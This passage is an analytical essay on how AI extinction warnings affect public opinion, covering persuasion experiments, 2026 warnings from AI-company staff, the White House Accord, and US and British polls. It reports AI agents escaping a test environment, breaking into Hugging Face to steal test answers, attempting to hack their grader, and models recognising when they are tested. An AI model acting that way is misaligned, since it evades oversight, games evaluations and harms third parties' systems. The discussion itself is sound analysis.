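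Finally, Soares had a stake in the outcome because he was the speaker and an author of both the book and the study. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the paper lists most of these weaknesses. But he helped choose the questions and interpret the answers, so a repeat by people with no connection to the book would be more convincing.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns for public awareness of these dangers, used a similar design. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes its study of 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Each group watched or read one real media item, such as a CNN video about Hawking's warning or a video of Musk. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study also classed 40% of participants as more aware, because after seeing the item they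 ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. But it classed anyone who ranked AI lower as showing no effect, so if 20% of people moved up and 20% moved down at random, this method would show increased awareness in 20% of them.

The weakest design is to ask people whether they have changed their minds. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot experiment in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. In AI Impacts' main round, people gave an estimate before and after seeing the material, and only 20% raised theirs. The two studies used different materials, but people who have just read a warning can easily say that it affected them.

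In July and August 2026, the market research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. It tested conservative and liberal men and women in separate groups. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

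For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with a real incident, named after the AI hosting company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", but it had also rewritten other parts of the script, which now admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The tests were plainly meant to find a persuasive case for regulation, but Engagious did not name its client or publish any scores or the number of participants. The finding is worth testing in an experiment but is only weak evidence by itself.

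### Whether a famous name matters

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly varied the messenger in an experiment on messages about AI's effect on the environment. They gave 2,142 Americans either no message or good or bad news from a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a news outlet. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI. The bad news also lowered expectations of AI's impact on humanity by about ten points, even though the message was about energy.

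This suggests content matters more than the messenger, but a scientist and a news outlet are both ordinary, fairly trusted sources. The result may not apply to Hawking, who was one of the most famous people in the world and was warning about the end of the human race.

The other evidence about names doesn't separate their effect from that of the message. YouGov's April 2023 experiment on the pause letter, which found no detectable effect, also told people what the signers feared. The articles quoting Musk and Hawking that Zhang and Dafoe tested in 2018 made different points, as did the texts Field gave to AI experts. In AI Impacts' test, the argument that experts put substantial probability on extinction did worst. One reader suggested that the text may have reassured participants, because it gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate while their own estimates averaged 24%.

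One reader of Otto's post thought the Observatory's video about Hawking seemed especially effective because of Hawking's reputation for genius. Another pointed out that most of the six-minute video was an interview with James Barrat, the writer whose book Musk had recommended in 2014, and that an article mainly about Hawking had done no better than the other items. *AI x-risk in the news*, the Observatory's follow-up study of seven news items and 350 Americans, reports that awareness rose more for items from outlets that people trusted. It rose in 52% of those given an item from *The Economist* but only about 30% of those given one from Fox News. However, each outlet had its own story, so the difference may come from the stories.

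No published experiment appears to have attributed the same extinction warning to a celebrity, an executive and an unknown scientist, so the effect of Hawking's name has not been tested directly. It would be hard to test now, since he is dead and his warning is well known. Fame may also matter mostly because it gets a warning noticed. If an unknown engineer had given Hawking's answer in 2014, the BBC would probably not have put it in a headline. An experiment that gives every participant the same text does not measure this effect.

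### One message and years of coverage

Most of these researchers questioned people within minutes of the message, but the blogger Scott Alexander surveyed his readers again a month later. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes his 2016 experiment, the closest in date to the famous warnings. He used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign each reader one of four essays on the danger of AI or an unrelated essay about whether we live in a simulation. He removed the authors' names. Readers became about half a point more concerned on a ten-point scale, and those given an essay on AI ended up more concerned than those given the unrelated one. About two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. His readers already knew a good deal about the subject, and 1,280 of the 3,627 who took the first survey did not take the second.

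How much this matters in practice depends on repetition. Suppose a warning raises someone's concern by half a point and a third of what remains fades every month. After a year almost nothing is left (0.5 × (2/3)¹² ≈ 0.004). If the person sees an equally effective warning every month, their concern levels off about 1.5 points higher than it started (0.5 / (1 − 2/3)). Alexander measured only the first month, and the tenth warning probably has less effect than the first, so steady coverage would probably raise concern by less than 1.5 points. A small effect in one experiment could therefore be compatible with either a large change over several years or none at all.

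Repeated coverage also differs from a single message because people talk about it with friends, see politicians respond to it, and may start to think of the worry as normal. They also see replies and reassurances, and can ignore stories that an experiment would have made them read. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, and that the international AI safety summit that November had little effect on them. The searches remained very low throughout, which suggests that few people followed up even the best-known warnings.

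The experiments suggest that any single warning in 2014 had a small effect. If a third of Americans noticed Hawking's answer, and it raised their estimates by the 1.3 points that AI Impacts found, the national average would have risen by about 0.4 points, too little for a poll of 1,000 people to detect. The effect may have been larger, because the argument was new to far more people in 2014 than in 2024. The newcomers at Harvard changed their views most, although Alexander's less informed readers moved only slightly more than the rest (0.8 points against 0.5), a difference he could not clearly separate from chance. People recruited after 2023 had already lived through years of warnings, and one more probably affects them less than the first did.

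## Warnings from inside the AI companies, 2026

In experiments, a single warning changes opinion only a little, but in 2026 the public heard new warnings almost every month, many from people building the most capable AI systems. Unlike Hawking, Musk and Gates in 2014 and 2015, these people could point to things AI systems had already done.

### From the House of Lords to Hugging Face

On 8 January members of the House of Lords debated how to keep advanced AI controllable. A Lords committee had set superintelligence aside in 2018, but Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that most speakers now took it seriously. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative who prepared his speech with help from the campaign group ControlAI, wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international agreement to prohibit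 it. He thought there might be only five years to act, and Baroness Cass feared there were fewer.

Baroness Kidron's worry was closer to what Samuel Butler had described. She argued that AI would escape human control because people had designed systems in which nobody is responsible and nobody can intervene in time, not because it suddenly became clever. Baroness Bennett, a Green, was sceptical about human-level AI. She said there was a great deal of hype, and that more and more experts doubted language models could reach that level without bodies.

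Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that the MI5 warning behind the debate was about responsibility, not science fiction. The government wanted to regulate most AI at the point of use, under existing rules such as data protection and equality law. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. That is a good objection for superintelligence, because a rule about use applies only once somebody is using the system, and a system could escape its makers before then. Leong answered that it was hard to know at which level to regulate.

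Fairfax also told the Lords that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, attributes a vaguer estimate to Amodei, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction. Later in January Amodei published a 38-page essay. He disliked "doomerism", which he thought had often borrowed the language of religion and science fiction, but he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

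*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) lists the disclosures Anthropic and OpenAI made over the next six months. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades in widely used software. On 4 June it reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and it became the first leading AI company to call for a mechanism for a coordinated global pause in AI development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face.

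A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the signers' complaint that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

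Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever as a signatory. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. One of his researchers, Leo Gao, went further than the statement. He compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, much as Eliezer Yudkowsky had in 2013, and said people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive.

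The signers' reasoning is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but each gains by racing whatever the others do, so they all race. Vernor Vinge used similar reasoning in 1993 to argue that nobody could stop. The signers concluded instead that someone had to create a way to verify a joint slowdown, because a company would accept one only if it could see that its rivals had slowed too.

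In August politicians and other companies joined in. On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg that "your companies are losing control of the AI technology you are developing" (Sanders, 2026). The same month Gates said that dealing with AI's risks should be the world's top priority. In July 2023 he had called the risks manageable. The two statements are compatible, but his emphasis had changed a good deal.

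On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter about computer security (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026). They expected attacks that use AI to become far more common within months, and wanted help for "the companies and public services our communities depend on", such as hospitals and water treatment plants (TheWrap, *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action*, 2026). TheWrap's first report was correct, but less than two weeks later it wrongly described the letter as a call to prepare the world for "an age of AI superintelligence" (TheWrap, 2026).

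### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and little known when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought many people at OpenAI did not understand what was at stake. He wrote that those at Anthropic did, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

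Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, but had not called it fake. Coxon also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to develop such systems.

Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote that AI could cause human extinction or something similarly bad in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

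The three statements differed more than the headlines suggested. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported that all three were warning of destruction "this decade". Coxon did say this, without giving a probability. Hubinger gave a probability for the decade ending in 2036. He thought the risk from present models was low, and feared a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems were improving themselves.

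Comparing Hubinger's 10% with the 8% that the most-cited AI authors gave Müller and Bostrom in 2013 still understates the difference. Those authors had to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist, and they had no deadline for the catastrophe. Hubinger's figure already allows for the possibility that superintelligence doesn't arrive by 2036. If he thought there was an 80% chance that it would, he would have to put the chance of extinction given its arrival at more than 12.5% (0.10 / 0.80).

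The replies are good evidence that Coxon did not invent his colleagues' fears, but weaker evidence that the fears are correct. Marks gave no figures for how concern rises with seniority. Anthropic's staff are also not a random sample of AI researchers. People who worry about AI are more likely to take a job there, and Amodei says that many employees joined because the company was known for responsible practices.

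By 9 September Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, and it soon passed 150 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. One person can add several views by scrolling past a post more than once. Sanders and the singer Sheryl Crow responded. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, called for a special session of Congress, and the Democrat Greg Casar declared an emergency. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

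Coxon lacked Hawking's fame but made headlines because he had worked on the systems he was warning about and had quit his job to give the warning. Kasperson and colleagues had expected such resignations to alarm the public. Ghaffary also attributes the attention to Americans' existing pessimism about AI, so Coxon may have voiced public fear more than he created it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the sharpest official rejection of the warning at a defence industry conference on 10 September. He called it a "doom loop", a fear of data centres and of change that someone had put into a well-written tweet, and thought that free markets, cooperation between companies and contact with the government could reduce the dangers. *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports these remarks and Michael's announcement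 at the conference that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

Michael was not neutral. He had led talks with Anthropic that collapsed early in the year, when the company refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Michael wrote that Amodei had "a God-complex", according to WTOP's *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). That doesn't make him wrong about Coxon. But his remedies rely on markets and voluntary cooperation, and Coxon's complaint was that market competition makes companies take the risk.

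### Amodei's plan, Musk's reply and the White House Accord

The weekend after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was speeding up the development of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
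2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because of legal obstacles to such coordination.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei had not signed the 2023 call for a pause, and he still thought it had made little sense because it was unclear what anybody would have done with the time. He compared studying the models of 2023 to learn how to align powerful AI with experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Sceptics argued in 2015 that people cannot usefully prepare for a machine they have not yet seen, and Amodei accepts that argument for earlier models but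 rejects it for today's.

Asked about Coxon on CNN, Amodei said that the resignation was aimed at an industry moving too fast and that "he wasn't calling out us" (NDTV Profit (2026)). Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly, though he also told an interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Amodei now regretted giving single probabilities of disaster, because the risk depends on what people choose to do. If the chance of catastrophe were 2% with careful companies and 30% with racing ones, and each case were equally likely, the overall figure would be 16% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30%), which hides how much the risk depends on the companies' choice. His point is fair, but he instead says that the right choices would make the risk very small, and he doesn't estimate how likely those choices are.

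Altman and Demis Hassabis supported the essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk first responded "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminal misuse, but it would do little about the danger Hubinger described, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

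Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing replied that Amodei was following a "Cold War playbook". The accusation had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep the American lead and backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). China has little reason to sign an agreement designed to keep it behind.

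On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. They specifically promised to prevent their models from hacking into other systems.

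The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't provide a common auditor or a single testing method. None of its four promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. At the signing, Trump said there would be a winner and a loser, and "you're probably not going to have a second place" (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

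The same day, Trump ordered government agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. In this usage, the term covers mail-sorting programs as well as machines that would surpass all humans. If the public adopts it, pollsters will have trouble finding out who fears superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

In November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily taken some first steps towards the framework and had begun working with outside evaluators.

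Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the plan. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz thinks those practices are still far from adequate, so rivals who follow Anthropic are also following it towards superintelligence. He also complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risk very small. Hubinger's reply to Coxon strengthens this complaint, because Hubinger is in charge of the problem at Anthropic and says the company has no plan to solve it.

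### AI that speeds up AI research

The warnings rest first on the process behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machines. Until recently nobody could observe it. Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of the company's code, which shows that AI now does much of the labour but doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If writing code takes 40% of the time needed to make a better model, and AI cuts that time to zero, the rest still takes 60% of the original time. The whole job then goes about 1.7 times as fast (1 / 0.6), however good AI becomes at coding.

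Amodei went further in September, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. His claim carries some weight because he can see his company's unreleased models, but outsiders cannot check it, and he made it while arguing for a policy.

A jump in the speed of AI research could be the start of an intelligence explosion, but only if further jumps follow. We would also see a single jump if AI had sped up the easy parts of research and the remaining parts, such as waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, were about to limit progress. The speed-up Amodei describes is so far consistent with Yudkowsky's "explosion", his "combustion", or a fizzle that starts after one good year.

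### Models that broke out of a test

The second reason is what OpenAI's models did in July. While the company was testing two of them on computer security in a closed environment, they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test, Nolan reports. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to its test. Amodei adds that the agents worked as a group, with some sacrificing themselves so the rest could succeed, and that they tried to hack the program grading them. When Anthropic and Meta checked, they found that some of their own models had also escaped their control, in less serious ways.

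One of the Outlook India articles gives a much milder account, describing the agent as working in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", which makes a break-in sound like a collaboration that went wrong.

In 2008, Steve Omohundro predicted similar behavior from an imagined chess robot. OpenAI's agents also had a narrow goal, a high score, and they pursued it in ways nobody wanted, without any sign of malice. The incident is therefore good evidence against the objection that only creatures shaped by evolution would seek access and resources they had not been given.

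It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The models had been set to hack as part of a test, and they attacked the wrong targets. People found the intruders, and OpenAI was still able to deactivate the unreleased model and lock it away. Nothing in these accounts shows a model making long-term plans against its makers. Amodei worries about what happens when capability grows and alignment doesn't. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The earliest of those dates is March 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. Even that disaster would be far from extinction.

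Coxon raised a problem that bears more directly on Bostrom's treacherous turn. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models now know when people are testing them and think about it, which is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognises a test can behave well just for the duration of the test, whatever its goals. This doesn't show that any model is hiding bad intentions, but it makes good test results less reassuring, and those results are much of what companies can offer the public as proof of safety.

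### Warnings before a stock listing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its staff gave these warnings, and OpenAI was expected to follow. Estimates of Anthropic's value reached about $2 trillion. Critics said the companies were using the warnings as advertising, since saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. They also said the companies wanted rules that would favor the firms already in the lead.

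Coxon had tried to answer the charge of marketing in advance by writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Mills that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to raise their value. The charge therefore fits him badly. VandeHei and Allen also report that the dozens of insiders they had talked to for months sounded increasingly frightened in private, although readers cannot check these anonymous conversations.

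The charge of marketing fits Amodei better, but it is too simple. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He objects that Amodei's company is winning the race, and that the leader of an industry should not set its speed. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would let companies slow down without giving up their commercial advantage. If everyone slows by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. A person can sincerely fear catastrophe and still prefer the remedy that hurts his own interests least. That is a good reason to have governments set the rules, but it is no reason to think the fear is false.

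OpenAI's behaviour also fits poorly with the theory that fear sells shares. After Coxon's resignation, Altman said that a listing in 2026 would be unwise, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) credited Coxon's tweet in its headline with postponing a trillion-dollar offering, but acknowledged that OpenAI might have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic continued with its own listing plans.

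### How 2026 differed from 2014

| | 2014 and early 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main speakers | Hawking, Musk and Gates | Researchers and chief executives at AI companies |
| Authority | Fame, and arguments borrowed from Good and Bostrom | Work on the systems themselves, including unreleased ones |
| Interest | Musk had invested in two AI companies; Hawking advised institutes that study the risk | Jobs, shares and a say in rules that would bind competitors |
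| Requests | More research; from Musk, some oversight | Outside evaluators, new laws and the means to slow down together |
| Official response within months | None aimed at superintelligence | A voluntary accord |

Vassilis Galanos complained that Hawking was an expert in something other than AI. That complaint doesn't apply to the company insiders who gave warnings in 2026, but they can be criticized for a conflict of interest, because the people who know most about unreleased systems work for the companies that will sell them. Hawking had little to gain financially from his warning, but he had no inside knowledge. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees might offer that knowledge without owning shares in the companies. Anthropic has begun to admit some, but how much they help the public will depend on what the company lets them publish.

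Governments reacted faster than they had a decade earlier. In October 2016 the White House concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Ten years later, three weeks after Coxon's post, a president signed an accord with "superintelligence" in its title. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the promises in the Accord are mostly about monitoring, audits and preventing models from hacking. The events at Hugging Face explain those promises at least as well as any warning about extinction does. In November Amodei was still proposing what a law might contain.

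## What polls found in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and five days later pollsters began asking Americans whether AI might destroy humanity. By the end of the month, 73% told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. But Americans had already become more negative about AI before September, and few pollsters had asked the same questions earlier in the year, so it is difficult to say how much the warnings added to public fear.

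### Opinion before the warnings

The Argument, an American online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% expected it and included AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2 / 27), compared with 5% of everyone else (4 / 73). The figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to how voters ranked AI as an issue.

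The headline's "don't care" goes too far, since people can care a lot about their third or fourth issue. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change that. Voters' views on jobs fit this explanation. They opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most contact with AI.

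At almost the same time, The Economist and the polling firm YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, without naming him, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. YouGov (2026) reports that 22% agreed and 50% disagreed, and concludes that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. That doesn't follow, because someone who thought a superintelligence had a one-in-three chance of killing everyone would also have to disagree with the claim that it certainly would.

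The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, though it had been 40% in 2023 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adults that ended on 2 April, 54% described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned.

### The September polls

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Those three groups add up to the 63% reported in many headlines. According to the Russian news site 72news.ru, another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none.

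The answer options went straight from "moderate" to "very small", so some people who thought the risk was small but not tiny probably picked "moderate". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the results accurately, but they don't support its headline. A person who sees a moderate risk of something happening one day may not be terrified, or even think about it often.

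CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were more pessimistic than optimistic about AI overall, but hopeful about what it could do for science.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults conducted from 24 to 27 September, found the highest level of concern. It reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The words "could potentially" make it easy to express some concern, and the question covers any way in which AI might threaten survival. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could answer "very concerned" without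 believing that a machine would ever act against its makers.

### Whether the September warnings moved opinion

None of the polls described here includes a tracking question about extinction asked both shortly before 8 September and afterwards. The closest comparisons are these:

| Subject of the question | Before the September warnings | After them |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly or developing too fast | 63% in February (Pew Research Center); 65% around 1 June (YouGov) | 64% in late September (AP-NORC) |
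| AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% in March (Quinnipiac) | 53% in late September (Quinnipiac) |
| AI will drive humanity extinct, or might destroy it | 27% "likely" around 1 June (The Argument) | 17% "almost certain", and another 20% "significant" risk (Politico) |
| Concern that AI will end the human race | 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in 2023 (YouGov) | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in mid-September (YouGov) |

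The answers on speed show no rise. The February figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the late September one from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). They look almost identical, but 16% told Pew they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Excluding people who were unsure, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (63 / 84), and 65% gave AP-NORC the equivalent answer (64 / 99). So the share may even have fallen, unless people with no firm view tend to choose "about right" when they can't say "not sure". Small changes in these figures mean little anyway, since YouGov got 71% on a similar question in early May and 65% three weeks later.

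Quinnipiac's question about daily life is the only one in the table that the same pollster asked in both the spring and late September of 2026. The figure was 55% in the March release, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and 53% in September, a difference well within chance. This is fairly good evidence that the warnings did not change how people expected AI to affect their ordinary lives, but the question does not measure fear of extinction. A woman who uses AI to plan meals and check her children's homework might read Coxon's post and come to believe that there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. She could still expect AI to do more good than harm in her day-to-day life, so her answer to Quinnipiac would not change.

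The two extinction polls are consistent with no change in opinion between June and September. People who told The Argument in June that extinction was likely would presumably have told Politico in September that it was almost certain or that the risk was significant. If everyone who chose "almost certain" and half of those who chose "significant" thought extinction likely, the September figure would be 27% (17 + 10), the same as in June. Other assumptions would give a rise or a fall. The Argument also surveyed only registered voters, while Politico surveyed all adults.

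YouGov's question about the end of the human race is the best of the four because it measures the fear directly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that by mid-September liberals' concern had risen 19 points since 2023, while conservatives' had barely changed. The rise among liberals could have come at any time in those three years, but Pew's polls suggest that much of it came before September. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, an 18-point rise that Coxon did not cause. The two questions are different, but a general turn against AI among liberals would explain both results.

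Two YouGov reports show some signs of a more sudden change. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports a poll taken between 18 and 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. They are the best evidence that events in September made a difference. But a rise since the spring would also include the effect of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July, which alarmed people independently of any warning.

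In Britain, the polling firm Opinium asked people whether the warnings had affected them. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it, with the vast majority using it less. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, the figure was about a third. Opinium's Priya Minhas took this as a sign that the warnings were changing behaviour as well as attitudes. She may be right, but someone who had lost interest in a chatbot in August could easily attribute that to Evan Hubinger's warning in September. Records of how often people used AI before and after 8 September would be much better evidence.

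### How the parties changed places

In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026, 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats said so, the first time that Democrats were the more worried party. Pew conducted the interviews from 22 to 28 June, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, so the shift came more than two months before Coxon resigned. The Republican figure had fallen from 59% in 2023, with the biggest drop among conservatives.

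Democrats have become more worried about several aspects of AI. The share who expect it to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share hardly changed. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that in a separate AP poll, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Liberals' growing fear of extinction therefore looks like part of a wider dislike of AI. Insiders' warnings may have contributed to that fear, but they can't explain why people also became more worried about jobs and the environment.

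Opinion may also have changed within the parties while the national figures stayed steady. Around 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll after the September warnings, about three-quarters of Democrats said it was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did. President Trump had by then rejected a slowdown, saying China would gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. If so, the warnings affected opinion partly by prompting his response. The two polls used different wording and methods, so the size of the fall among Republicans is uncertain.

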